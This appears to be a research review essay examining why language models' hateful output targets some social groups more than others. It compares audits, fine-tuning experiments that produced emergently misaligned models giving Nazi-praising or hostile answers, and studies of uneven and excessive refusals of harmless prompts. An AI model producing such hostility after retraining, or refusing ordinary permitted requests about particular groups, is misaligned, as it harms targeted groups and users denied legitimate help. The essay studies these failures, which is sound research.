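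*Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test of four Chinese models, covering 240 social groups. When the models played "a nasty person", the groups that drew the highest toxicity scores differed.

| Model | Groups with the highest scores |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | younger sisters (0.92), middle-school students (0.86) |
| Qwen-Turbo | rural people (0.72) |
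| Hunyuan-Standard | sons (0.69) |
| Ernie-4.5-Turbo | male classmates and people from Liaoning (0.60 each) |

These groups are mostly ones that a spiteful relative or a school bully would target, rather than a Nazi. That fits the idea that different characters have different enemies. But if "a nasty person" were one type with fixed enemies, the four models should have agreed more on the targets. Either each model has learned a different nasty person, or the model matters more than the character. Chance also easily affects the scores, because each is the highest among several answers and the table shows only the highest-scoring of 240 groups.

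Playing a character made some models much more toxic than others. When Qwen was asked for toxic text, its median answer was about 9.4 times as toxic with a "hateful" character as without one, while the increase in Hunyuan rarely exceeded 1.3 times. These multipliers alone don't show which groups are targeted more. If a character made a model ten times as hostile towards every group, each group's share of the hostility would stay the same.

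### One character or many

If retraining always brought out the same villainous character, models with the same rate of misalignment should misbehave in similar ways. Domingues and colleagues tested this with EMERGE, a benchmark that separately measures eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and abusive content. They retrained eight models with public weights on each of 13 datasets, making 104 retrained models. They compared each retrained model's misalignment rate on the eight questions from the original experiment with its results on EMERGE.

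EMERGE scores each behaviour by how much of the remaining room for deterioration the retraining used up:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before).

For example, if a behaviour rises from 10% to 32.5% of answers, the shift is the rise divided by the largest rise possible, 0.225 ÷ 0.9, or 0.25. Among the 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates on the original questions, the median gap on the behaviour where they differed most was 0.28. Random variation in the test items would produce a gap of about 0.07. Two models with the same rate on the original questions can therefore behave badly in quite different ways, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they adopt the same villainous character.

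The comparison is less damaging to this view than it seems. The many exact ties among the 104 models suggest that many of them scored zero on the original questions, so they may not have adopted a villainous character at all. Among five models that scored between 45% and 48%, the patterns of behaviour overlapped substantially. Domingues and colleagues caution that this may be a ceiling effect, since badly misaligned models have less room to differ.

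The eight behaviours also tended to rise and fall together. A single shared component accounted for 77.5% of the variation between models, after the researchers removed differences between the datasets. They summarise this with an effective number of dimensions,

1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares of variation),

which would be 8 if the behaviours varied independently and equally, and 1 if they moved in perfect step. The result was 1.63. Defenders of the character view can read this as one broad bad character with some local variation, mostly in deception. But a general loss of restraint would also raise all the behaviours together, so the shared component does not establish that a character is responsible.

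EMERGE gives some information about targets, although its discrimination test measures whether a model fills gaps in ambiguous situations with stereotypes, not hatred directly. The average shift was 0.262 for questions about religion, 0.252 for social class, 0.237 for gender identity, 0.224 for race and 0.205 for sexual orientation. If one Nazi character dominated, one might expect the results for religion or race to differ more from those for social class. However, these averages combine all 104 retrained models, which would hide several characters with different enemies. The benchmark also tests whether models agree with toxic statements about particular groups, but the published results combine the groups.

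Retraining these models on insecure code itself had little visible effect. The average rate on the original questions stayed at 0.00, although the discrimination score rose by 0.18. Insecure code therefore does not make every model give Nazi-praising answers like GPT-4o's.

### Misalignment from harmless data

A hateful character may also be unnecessary to explain such output. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research on human-like failures in AI often jumps from behaviour to an explanation based on motives or personality. To illustrate this, they retrained Llama 3.1 8B on two harmless but unusual datasets, one of unpopular aesthetic tastes and one about excrement. After this training, 5.88% and 4.52% of the coherent answers, respectively, were misaligned. Training a model on odd material may therefore weaken its safeguards without giving it a malicious character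 to imitate.

These rates are well below the 20% that Betley and colleagues found for GPT-4o, but the comparison is weak because Llama 3.1 8B is a much smaller model and the scoring differed. When Gupta and colleagues re-scored identical answers with different judge models and cut-off rules, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A difference between 5% and 12% in two separate papers may therefore come entirely from the scoring.

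Ordinary retraining does not seem enough to cause the effect. Domingues and colleagues trained matching control models, nearly all on the same questions but with good answers. The controls shifted by −0.023 on average, compared with 0.233 for the models trained on bad answers. Misalignment therefore depends on the content of the training answers, although harmless content can sometimes cause it.

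Defenders of the character view could reply that perverse tastes and jokes about excrement also suggest a character, perhaps a contrarian or a troll. This is plausible, but if bad code implies a villain, crude jokes imply a troll and a love of Wagner implies Hitler, one can invent a suitable character after almost any result. The character view then risks circular reasoning, as the stereotype view does, so it needs predictions written down in advance.

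### Measuring target shares by character

No published audit appears to report how hostile output is divided among target groups for each character a model adopts. A test of this view would compare characters with different enemies, such as a Nazi, an anti-feminist troll and a Stalinist official. The official should attack landowners and priests more than the other two do. A cartoon villain with no ethnic or religious hatreds would serve as a comparison. Researchers would first predict each character's targets from writing by real people of that type, or from fiction for the villain.

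Researchers would then bring out each character in several models without naming any target group. They would use at least two methods, such as retraining on harmless biographical facts and changing the instructions. If both methods produced the same targets, the method would be a less likely cause. The retraining would need several separate runs. Every version would receive the same neutral questions, which would leave the choice of target open, and the people or judge models labelling the answers would not be told which character had produced them.

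The character view predicts that each group's share of the hostile output will change with the character and be similar when different models play the same character. If stereotypes in the training text determine the targets regardless of who is speaking, the shares should stay about the same across characters. The results could also be mixed, with the Nazi character attacking Jews in every model while the targets of "a nasty person" vary as they did in the Chinese test.

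The test would need a large sample. If 20% of a character's hostile answers target one group, estimating that share from 400 hostile answers gives a margin of error of about four percentage points. If 20% of a model's answers were misaligned and a tenth of those attacked a group, collecting 400 hostile answers would take 20,000 answers for every character in every model.

A smaller version could use the toxic persona feature. Researchers would turn it up in steps and count how often the model attacked each group at each level. If total hostility rose but each group's share stayed constant, the feature would be amplifying the model's existing pattern of hostility. If the share of attacks on Jews grew, the feature would also be directing hostility at particular groups.

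Liu and colleagues have released their collection of more than 1.4 million generated texts, in which the same models describe the same 240 groups with and without each character. Anyone could use it to check whether switching the character from a dictator to a "nasty person" changes how the groups rank by the hostility they receive, or only the amount of abuse. The results would be hostility rates rather than target shares.

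## The view that gaps in safety tuning decide

The explanations based on word counts, stereotypes and characters all concern what a model would write without safety training. But developers train models on examples of requests to decline. No set of examples covers every group equally, so hostile output may fall mostly on the groups that the examples left out. Even if a model learned equally ugly things about two groups, it might repeat only those about the group its developers overlooked.

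Safety tuning can change a model's output enough to make this view plausible. On one set of harmful requests, Al Hasan and Biswas found harmful compliance rates of 0.30% for Meta's Llama 3 8B and 29.71% for DeepSeek-R1-7B, a model of about the same size. Rates also stayed similar across generations of the same model family, which suggests that they depend mostly on how the developer tunes its models. If tuning can make a hundredfold difference between models, then tuning that treats groups even slightly unequally could outweigh large differences in the pretraining text.

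### How a group's name becomes a reason to refuse

Developers usually start from a written policy on hate speech. Red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, then write requests to test the model. Other workers or a stronger model judge its answers, and developers train it on those judgements. Hate speech policies commonly list disability alongside race and religion, so a gap in protection is more likely to come from the training examples than from the policy.

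*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) examines Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a public set of safety-tuning examples that developers have used to train more than 200 models. Crowdworkers asked a model for help in about 73% of the data and tried to get harmful answers from it in the rest. Nobody gave them a definition of harm, so these red-team requests reflect whatever came to mind. The researchers sorted the requests by topic and found clusters for racist language, theft, drugs and harmful pranks, but none for abuse of disabled people.

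"Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the red-team part of the dataset, while "old", "young" and "American" appeared more often in the helpful part. A model can learn from this imbalance that certain names predict a request it should decline. Suppose a name appears in 2% of red-team requests and 0.2% of helpful ones. Given the sizes of the two parts, the odds that a request containing the name is a red-team request are

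(0.27 × 0.02) ÷ (0.73 × 0.002) ≈ 3.7.

That is a probability of about 79%, compared with 27% for requests in general. A model that relies on this pattern will tend to refuse even harmless requests that contain the name.

Chehbouni and colleagues tested this on three small, older models without extensive safety training. They trained each model once on the full dataset and once with all requests containing any of 50 identity terms removed. Removing those requests lowered the refusal rate for harmless prompts from 33.74% to 23.18% in GPT-2 and from 25.95% to 21.41% in OPT. In Pythia, the rate rose slightly, from 16.00% to 17.17%. All three models refused fewer unsafe prompts after the removal, so part of the drop in GPT-2 and OPT may reflect a general loss of caution rather than a weaker reaction to identity terms.

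The researchers wrote harmless questions that differed only in the identity term. GPT-2, trained on the full dataset, refused 92% of the questions containing "African American" and 88% of those containing "Hispanic", but only 30% of those containing "young" and 20% of those containing "older".

The model had probably learned something crude. In a sample of 4,200 answers that crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful, 11.8% declined the request or explained why it was harmful. Another 44.5% didn't address the request at all, for example by claiming not to understand. A model trained on such answers may learn to apologise when certain names appear, but not to recognise hatred.

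### Which requests three chatbots refused

Khorramrouz and Levy made the fullest comparison between groups, testing GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. All 32,800 requests asked for something harmful, so an ideal model would have refused every one. The wording was the same for all 41 groups, so harsher requests about some groups cannot explain the differences in refusal rates.

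| Category | Best protected | Least protected |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Jews and Muslims, in every model | Taoists, in every model, with Christians and atheists close behind |
| Nationality | Mexicans, in the top three in every model | Americans, Canadians and French people |
| Gender | transgender women and men, except in GPT-4o | men and women |
| Sexual orientation | varies by model | heterosexual people |

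The best-protected groups are mostly familiar targets of prejudice, as one would expect if developers focused on well-known kinds of hatred. The other nationalities with high refusal rates varied by model, and included Chinese people and Iranians in GPT-4o, Ethiopians and Congolese people in Llama, and Ethiopians, Turks and Indians in Gemini. These differences could come from the examples each developer used for safety tuning.

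GPT-4o showed no significant difference between genders. The paper gives a p-value of 0.087 in the text and 0.209 in a table, and the test statistic matches the value in the table. Both p-values are above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

With so many requests, even a small difference can be statistically significant. Cramér's V measures the size of a difference from 0 (none) to 1 (the group completely determines the response). With three types of response, it is

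*V* = √(χ² ÷ (2 × number of responses)),

where χ² is the test statistic. Using the published statistics, *V* for gender is 0.04 in GPT-4o and 0.33 in Llama, which is close to what statisticians usually call a large effect. For religion, it is about 0.2 in GPT-4o and 0.3 in Llama. The unevenness is therefore substantial, and it depends heavily on the model.

The refusals seem to come from the models themselves rather than from a separate filter, since changing Gemini's adjustable safety filter from off to blocking only high-risk content made little difference to the overall mix of responses. The models also seemed to treat a single group's name as a trigger. When Khorramrouz and Levy paired an often-refused group with a rarely refused one, as in "Mexican men", the refusal rate was generally close to that of the often-refused group alone. But a sensible policy would produce the same result,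 since an attack on Mexican men is an attack on Mexicans.

The length of the refusals may be another clue. When a model refused the same request about all five gender groups, it usually wrote the longest refusal for men. Short stock replies for the other groups would make sense if the model had seen many similar examples about them in training. But Khorramrouz and Levy did not examine training data, so their results show that refusals were uneven but not why.

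Pictures can also set off refusals. *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) tested six models with neutral questions about pictures of people from five ethnic groups. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of the questions about Asian people and 49.1% of those about Middle Eastern people. Alibaba's Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% for Asian people and 35.4% for Black people. The other four models refused at most 2.2% for any group. The gaps in the first two models persisted when real photographs replaced the generated images. There may be good reason for a model not to guess someone's character from a photograph, but that reason applies equally to every group. Asian people also do not stand out as the most frequent victims in the text audits, so a high refusal rate for a group does not always mean that models are especially likely to attack it.

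### Disabled people and the size of the gaps

The coverage view would be most convincing if neglected groups received more hostile output when users asked for it. Al Hasan and Biswas appear to have found this for disabled people. They conclude that models strongly protect racial and religious groups but fail to block attacks on disabled people "across all ecosystems". They suggest that safety datasets concentrate on the most publicly visible kinds of hatred.

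Their figures for individual groups support that conclusion much less strongly. The table lists harmful compliance on ToxiGen, a large collection of hateful and harmless statements about 13 groups.

| Model | Mental disability | Physical disability | Jews | Muslims | Group with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 8.99% | 3.95% | 3.69% | 3.95% | mental disability (8.99%) |
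| Jais 7B | 2.52% | 2.08% | 2.54% | 1.37% | women (3.80%) |
| Silma 9B | 3.14% | 2.47% | 2.69% | 2.20% | women (3.65%) |
| Teuken 7B | 0.83% | 0.48% | 0.98% | 0.44% | Latinos (1.04%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.59% | 0.15% | Jews (0.59%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06% | 0.07% | 0.19% | 0.04% | women (0.20%) |

The paper's text gives the number of models as 21, but its results list 22. Mental disability has the highest rate outright only in Airavata, and it ties for highest with three other groups in Qwen-2-7B, at 0.03%. Physical disability does not have the highest rate in any model. Averaged over the 21 models other than Airavata, mental disability ranks fifth of the 13 groups at 0.36%, behind women (0.47%), Chinese people (0.43%), Jews (0.39%) and Latinos (0.38%). Physical disability ranks twelfth and Muslims last.

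The finding that disabled people have the least protection therefore depends largely on one Indian model. Al Hasan and Biswas illustrate the problem by quoting a DeepSeek answer that insults mentally ill people, but the two DeepSeek models have harmful compliance rates of only 0.05% and 0.00% for mental disability. They acknowledge that they cannot verify their explanation from the models' behaviour. They infer it because they see a consistent pattern across models, but the rates are not consistent.

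Airavata's gap is large enough to matter. If about half of the statements about each group were hateful, it gave roughly 840 harmful answers about mental disability and 260 about Asian people, from between 9,000 and 10,000 hateful prompts each. Llama 3.1 8B gave roughly 19 harmful answers about women and four about Muslims. That difference is probably not due to chance, but one judge model put Llama's overall rate of harmful answers at 0.11% and a second put it at 1.12%, so the choice of judge affects the rate far more than the group does. The gaps in Jais and Silma fall between these extremes. Jais's rate was nearly three times as high for women as for Muslims, and Silma's was twice as high for women as for Asian people.

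Over-refusal differs more clearly between groups. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32% of harmless ToxiGen prompts about Jews and 11.52% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.61% across all groups. Under the same assumption about the prompts, it refused about 1,600 harmless prompts about Jews. An earlier version, Llama 3 8B, refused to respond when a user wrote that they were proud of their Jewish heritage. Such refusals discourage Jews from discussing their own lives and do nothing to prevent hatred.

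High refusal rates also do not guarantee that a group is safe. Llama 3.1 8B refused harmless prompts most often when they concerned Jews, yet its rate of complying with harmful prompts was second-highest for Jews. That rate is too low for the ranking to mean much, but there is no sign that the extra refusals protected Jews better.

### Persian and open models

Safety examples may be scarcer in some languages than in others. One can look for such differences by asking the same chatbot about the same group in two languages. *Lost in Translation*, published in July 2026 by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US advocacy group that campaigns against antisemitism, compared answers in English and Persian. In March 2026, ADL researchers put eight questions about antisemitism and the war in Iran to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1. Asking each question of each model ten times in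 each language would give 640 answers, but ADL reports 800.

All four chatbots were less willing to identify and reject antisemitism in Persian than in English. When a question described US behaviour towards Iran as "Jewlike", Gemini called the word antisemitic in English, but in Persian it usually discussed national interests and seldom mentioned antisemitism. Asked whether Donald Trump was a puppet for the Jews, Grok firmly rejected the idea in English, but in Persian it denied the claim only "in the strictest sense" and stressed Israeli influence.

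These results fit the idea that safety tuning protects Jews less well in Persian, but other causes could produce the same difference. ADL points out that the Persian word for "Jewlike" is a common, if derogatory, adjective, and that antisemitism is probably identified less often in Persian text than in English text. The chatbots may therefore have learned the difference in pretraining. Some of the Persian answers were also worse for reasons unrelated to safety. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in English and none in Persian, and several Persian answers treated the war as hypothetical.

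The test was also qualitative, since ADL's researchers compared the answers by reading them, using machine translations of the Persian, and published no rate of hostile answers. A native speaker reviewed a sample of 20. The questions concerned only Jews, so the test cannot show whether protection for Muslims, women or Bahá'ís also weakens in Persian. It is reasonable evidence that a chatbot's treatment of a group can depend on the language, but weak evidence that safety tuning is the cause.

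Safety tuning is also less reliable protection in models with public weights, because anyone can download them and train it away. ADL's *The Safety Divide* (December 2025) tested 17 such models with ten prompts, each repeated ten times. The models gave harmful responses to 14% of requests for Holocaust denial, and none refused a prompt based on the myth of a global Jewish conspiracy. Among the open models ADL compared across all prompts, Microsoft's Phi-4 had the highest refusal rate, at 63%. GPT-4o, which OpenAI runs on its own servers, refused 82%. ADL left OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b out of most comparisons because it refused almost everything.

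The harm figures are rough because ADL's software searched for words such as "racist", "kill" and "discriminate". It could flag an answer that condemned racism, although staff also reviewed responses. Such false flags may help explain why GPT-5 had a harmful-content rate of 26% and GPT-4o a rate of 0%, since ADL notes that GPT-5 tends to give partial, safe answers where GPT-4o would refuse. A model that refused every request without using a flagged word would also get a perfect overall score. ADL calls the work exploratory.

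The study tested the models as released, so it shows differences in their original tuning rather than the effect of removing that tuning. It also included no matched requests about other groups, so its evidence that some open models protect Jews poorly does not establish that they protect other groups better.

Public safety results for newer models are often too general to fill this gap. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives each model a single score on BBQ, a test of whether models answer questions using stereotypes. The scores range from 0.93 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.99 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's 2026 system card (safety document) for Claude Sonnet 5 summarises the model's responses to prompts about bias as similar to those of earlier models. A model's average could stay the same while its protection improved for one group and worsened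 for another.

### Well protected and often attacked

Jews and Muslims are among the groups that models most often refuse to attack, but also among those they attack most when that protection fails. This is the hardest fact for the coverage view to explain. GPT-4o is a particularly clear example because it appears in Khorramrouz and Levy's test of refusals and in AE Studio's retraining experiment.

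| Group | GPT-4o's refusal of harmful requests | Answers after AE Studio retrained GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Jews | among the two highest of ten religions | most extreme hostility of any group |
| Muslims | among the two highest | hostile content in 7% of cases |
| Christians | among the three lowest | hateful statements in under 5% |

Jews fared worse than Christians even though Christians were less protected, which counts against the view that the least-protected groups suffer the most hostility. The comparison is imperfect because one test used harmful requests and the other used neutral questions, but that difference alone seems unlikely to explain the result.

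PaLM 2 presents a similar difficulty, since its filter was strictest about religions, yet Jews and Muslims were among its ten most frequent targets.

Gaps in safety tuning could explain hostility toward disabled people. If developers collect few examples of abuse against them, a model will refuse such abuse less often and produce more of it, as may have happened with mental disability in Airavata. This explanation cannot work for Jews, because models' high refusal rates for antisemitic abuse suggest that developers did not overlook this group.

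A defender of the coverage view could reply that safety tuning misses certain situations rather than certain groups. Safety examples may teach a model to decline a direct request for an insult about Jews, but not to stop when an attack on Jews appears in the third rewrite of a text about someone else. This is plausible, since the insecure-code models of Betley and colleagues typically still refused explicit harmful requests while giving disturbing answers to harmless questions. But a gap of this kind should leave every group exposed, so it doesn't explain why so much of the hostile text attacks Jews.

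### Tuning as suppression

The puzzle largely disappears if safety tuning suppresses hostile associations without removing them. On this view, a model learns in pretraining which accusations go with which groups, and tuning makes it unlikely to repeat them in situations that resemble the safety examples. In other situations the tuning can fail, and the old associations then determine which groups the model targets.

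The groups with the worst associations may also receive the most protection, because a history of hatred can produce both. The long history of hatred against Jews has put many accusations against them into the pretraining text, and it has also led developers and red-teamers to write many safety-tuning examples about Jews. Stronger protection for a group would then be a sign that the model has more hostility toward that group to suppress.

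Under the earlier accounting, the ranking can reverse because hostile output depends on both the number of hostile mentions and the chance that the output gets past safety tuning. The figures are invented.

| Group | Hostile mentions | Pass rate with tuning | Hostile output | Pass rate once tuning fails | Hostile output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jews | 5,000 | 2% | 100 | 80% | 4,000 |
| Disabled people | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 80% | 800 |
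| Taoists | 10 | 50% | 5 | 80% | 8 |

While the safety tuning works, disabled people receive 74% of the hostile output and Jews receive 25%. When the tuning fails equally for everyone, Jews receive 83% and disabled people 17%. Taoists have the weakest protection while the tuning works, but they are not a major target in either case because the model has so little hostile material about them.

Chehbouni and colleagues cite research on superficial alignment, the idea that safety training mostly changes the style of a model's answers and leaves much of its underlying knowledge in place. Several results described earlier fit this account. Llama 2 resisted requests for toxic text but still linked Muslims with hostile sentences. GPT-4 Turbo wrote polite biographies of people with Jewish names, but readers found these characters colder and more dominant than those with other names.

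AE Studio's retraining of GPT-4o on code with security holes is stronger evidence. The code contains no accusations against Jews, so the model must have learned the material for its attacks beforehand. But the experiment cannot show whether the model learned it in pretraining or from the hateful examples in safety tuning.

Safety tuning may itself help to create the targets. Red-team data contains hateful requests, and Chehbouni and colleagues found that 43.7% of the preferred answers in their sample were harmful, chosen only because the alternative was worse. Tuning may also teach a model which attacks people consider most unacceptable, and a model that later turns towards bad behaviour could produce those attacks in particular.

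For Muslims, the evidence favours the view that safety tuning suppresses a hostile association the model already has. GPT-3 linked Muslims with violence before OpenAI retrained it to be less toxic, so the association did not depend on that retraining. There is no equally clear before-and-after comparison for Jews.

Safety tuning can protect a group strongly without that group becoming a major target after retraining. All three chatbots in Khorramrouz and Levy's test protected Mexicans strongly, but the retrained GPT-4o made hateful statements in less than 5% of its answers about Hispanics. Developers may have protected Mexicans more than the model's own associations required, or the retraining may have brought out a character hostile to other groups. Tuning can explain why such hostility is hidden in ordinary use, but the preference for some targets over others must come from pretraining,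 the adopted character, or both.

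## The view that measurement produces part of the pattern

The explanations so far assume that the audits recorded real differences in how models treat groups. A sceptic can accept that models produce hostile text but argue that some of the unevenness may come from the judges, prompts and lists of groups that the auditors used.

### Judges that score groups differently

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave about 1.3 million artificial sentences to seven moderation systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective, and four general language models. Each hateful sentence combined the word "all" or "some", one of 125 groups and one of about 55 hateful phrases, and most also contained a call for hostility or violence. Every group appeared with the same phrases, so any difference between two groups' scores comes from their names.

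The systems scored each sentence for hate from 0 to 1. The average was 0.822 for sexual orientations, 0.786 for races, 0.737 for religions and 0.719 for disabilities, but only 0.557 for political ideologies and 0.500 for interest groups such as animal rights activists. These averages exaggerate the bias. The list mixes neutral names with slurs, which tend to raise the score, so a category with many slurs gets a higher average. In addition, many definitions of hate speech cover race and religion but not hobbies or causes, so there is some reason to score an insult to activists lower.

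Scores for single groups are more informative. The table gives the average scores for hateful sentences about Christians and about "woke people".

| System | Christians | "Woke people" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.027 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.814 | 0.417 | 0.397 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 | 0.104 |
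| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| Perspective | 0.588 | 0.508 | 0.080 |

An auditor using Mistral's service would conclude that the text was about equally hateful towards both groups, while one using OpenAI's would conclude that it was about twice as hateful towards Christians. The systems also disagreed about more frequent targets. For example, scores for Asians ranged from 0.627 in Perspective to 0.999 in Mistral's service.

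A judge turns scores into labels by applying a cut-off, which can also differ between groups. Fasching and Lelkes inferred that Mistral's service flags everything above 0.629 and OpenAI's everything above about 0.40. The general language models had no fixed cut-off. Mistral Large, for example, tended to start flagging sentences about Christians at a score of about 0.4 and sentences about Asians at about 0.5, so it could give two sentences with the same score different labels.

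The effect on a hostility rate follows from simple arithmetic:

measured rate = true rate × share of hateful answers caught + (1 − true rate) × share of harmless answers wrongly flagged.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers about each of two groups are hateful. A judge that never flags a harmless answer, but catches 90% of the hateful answers about one group and 60% of those about the other, will report rates of 9% and 6%. False alarms matter more when hateful answers are rare. If the true rate is 0.1% for both groups, and the judge catches 90% of the hateful answers but wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers about one group and 0.1% of those about the other, it will report 1.09% and 0.19%, a nearly sixfold gap between groups that the model treats identically. Many of the harmful compliance rates that Al Hasan and Biswas report are below 1%, so false alarms could distort them in the same way.

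Some automated judges give a sentence a higher score because of the group it names. Most of the systems in Fasching and Lelkes's test gave friendly sentences without slurs an average score below 0.02, but Mistral's service and Perspective averaged about 0.1. Mistral's service scored friendly sentences about white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them at 0.02. When a friendly sentence contained a slur, the average score across systems was 0.616 for the most severe anti-Black slur and 0.526 for antisemitic slurs, but under 0.035 for political labels such as "commies".

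The study shows that judges disagree, but not which is right. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, the researchers are now comparing the scores with people's judgements. Artificial sentences are also simpler than what models write. *HateBench* (2025) found that detectors struggle with hate speech from newer language models, which have a larger vocabulary. A judge that did well on older text may therefore do worse in a current audit.

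### Reliable labels for refusals, unreliable labels for harm

Khorramrouz and Levy had two people check 500 of the labels in their study of refusals. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the judge's labels that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases that the judge finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The score was 98.4% for refusals, 55.9% for partial refusals and 53.5% for compliance. The overall score of 92.5% hides the two low scores because it weights each type of response by how common it is. About 86% of the sample must have been refusals to produce that average.

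The judge often mistook full compliance for partial refusal. Both kinds of answer contain the harmful text, so an auditor can avoid much of the error by counting them together. The ranking of groups depends mainly on the refusal rates, which are much more reliable. A search for stock phrases identified most refusals, and each tested model then classified the rest of its own answers. Because each model had a different judge, comparisons between groups within one model are more trustworthy than comparisons between models.

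Al Hasan and Biswas found the same contrast using two judge models, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. Across models and benchmarks, the judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. The judges disagreed mostly about answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help.

One of the researchers then read 50 cases in which the judges had disagreed, and agreed with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. These numbers add up to 88, so the researcher must have agreed with both judges in at least 38 cases. That is possible if the check treated refusals and harmless answers as the same, but then the judges disagreed about harm in at most 12 cases. The check is therefore weak evidence that the Llama judge, which produced the main results, is the better one.

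### Members and non-members of a group

People also disagree about what is hateful, and the direction of the disagreement depends on the group. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 ratings from 828 people in the United States on 6,822 posts about eight groups. Each post received three ratings from members of the group it concerned and three from other people.

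Members and non-members disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Non-members more often saw harm where members saw none, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ people, Jews and Black people. In posts about Asians, non-members more often missed harm that members recognised. Disagreements were more evenly split between the two kinds in posts about Muslims, Latinos and Mexicans.

Membership does not account for all of the 27.5%. Any two panels of three people will disagree about some posts, and agreement among all the raters was modest. On a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, it ranged from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ people to 0.47 for posts about women.

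Existing detection tools matched the members' labels 63.6% of the time. This is a poor result, because about 40% of the posts were toxic, so labeling every post harmless would be right about 60% of the time. When the researchers added a short conversation around each post, accuracy fell to 59.6%.

This is some of the best evidence for the measurement view. A judge trained on non-members' labels would probably exaggerate hostility towards Jews, women, Black people and LGBTQ people, and all four are on the lists of groups that PaLM 2 and Mistral attacked most. The posts also come from ToxiGen, the dataset Al Hasan and Biswas used for their figures for each group. If ToxiGen's own labels have the same bias, Al Hasan and Biswas may have counted as hateful some prompts about Jews that most Jews would consider harmless.

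### Unequal prompts

*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes four biases that a test dataset can have: unrepresentative coverage, biased annotation, leaked stereotypes, and metrics that behave differently for different groups. A benchmark can also give misleading results if it contains more toxic prompts about one group than another.

Suppose a model refuses 50% of toxic prompts and 10% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. A benchmark has 100 prompts about each of two groups.

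| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 80 | 40 |
| Harmless prompts | 20 | 60 |
| Toxic prompts refused | 40 | 20 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 2 | 6 |
| Raw refusal rate | 42% | 26% |
| Adjusted refusal rate | 34% | 34% |

The model seems far more protective of A, although it treats the groups identically. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by giving every group the same mixture of prompts:

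P(refusal | group, adjusted) = sum over prompt types *t* of P(refusal | group, *t*) × P(*t*).

Here *t* is either toxic or harmless, and P(*t*) is that type's share of the whole benchmark. In the example, 120 of the 200 prompts are toxic, so the adjusted rate for both groups is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 34%. The gap between a group's raw and adjusted rates equals

(toxic share for the group − toxic share overall) × (refusal rate for toxic prompts − refusal rate for harmless prompts).

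For A, this is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percentage points. A gap therefore appears only if the benchmark is unbalanced and the model responds differently to the two types of prompt.

The real gaps were much smaller. The largest was 1.16 points in Llama 3 8B and 2.16 in Teuken, a European model. If another group in Teuken had an equally large gap in the opposite direction, the mixture of prompts could create a difference of about 4.3 points between the two groups. That is enough to reorder groups with similar refusal rates, but it cannot explain most of the unevenness in the audits. The mixture does not affect measures of over-refusal or harmful compliance, because each uses only one type of prompt. Khorramrouz and Levy avoided the problem by using the same requests for every group.

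The adjustment still treats all toxic prompts as alike, but ToxiGen contains both open and subtle insults. If the toxic prompts about one group are mostly open insults and those about another are mostly subtle ones, a model may refuse the open insults more often without favouring either group, and the adjustment will not remove that difference.

### Missing groups and rare names

An audit cannot rank a group it does not test. Khorramrouz and Levy's 41 groups cover gender, sexual orientation, religion and nationality, but not race or disability, so they could not test whether disabled people have the least protection. To save computing time, they used ten common religions and the three most populous countries in each region. Suvarna and colleagues kept eight of ToxiGen's 13 groups, which did not include disabled people, partly because their recruitment platform had enough members of those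 eight to serve as raters. Some groups therefore recur as targets partly because auditors keep testing them.

A group's rank also depends on how finely the list divides people. If 12% of attacks fall on Asians, but an auditor counts Chinese, Japanese and Indian people separately at 4% each, a group that receives 6% of the attacks will rank above all three.

Some audits avoid judges by measuring the probability that a model assigns to a group's name or to a whole sentence. These measures can penalise rare names, because a sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and an uncommon name lowers that product whatever the sentence means.

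| Name | Probability in a neutral sentence | Probability in a hostile sentence | Rise in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1% | 2% | 1 | 2 |
| Rare | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.09 | 10 |

In this invented example, the hostile wording doubles the probability of the common name and multiplies that of the rare name by ten. An auditor who compares ratios will conclude that the model links hostility more strongly with the rare group, but one who compares raw probabilities or percentage-point increases will conclude that the link is stronger for the common group. The association audit by Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues measures percentage-point increases, so it may understate hostility towards rarely mentioned groups. Elsafoury and Hartmann reduced the problem by comparing toxic and harmless sentences that contained the same name.

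Rarity does not explain why Jews ranked high in the association audit. Both training collections that Trhlik and colleagues examined mention Jews much less often than women, men, white people or Black people, all of whom were on the audit's main list. If the five models learned from similar text, rarity should have pushed Jews down the ranking.

### Ceilings and floors

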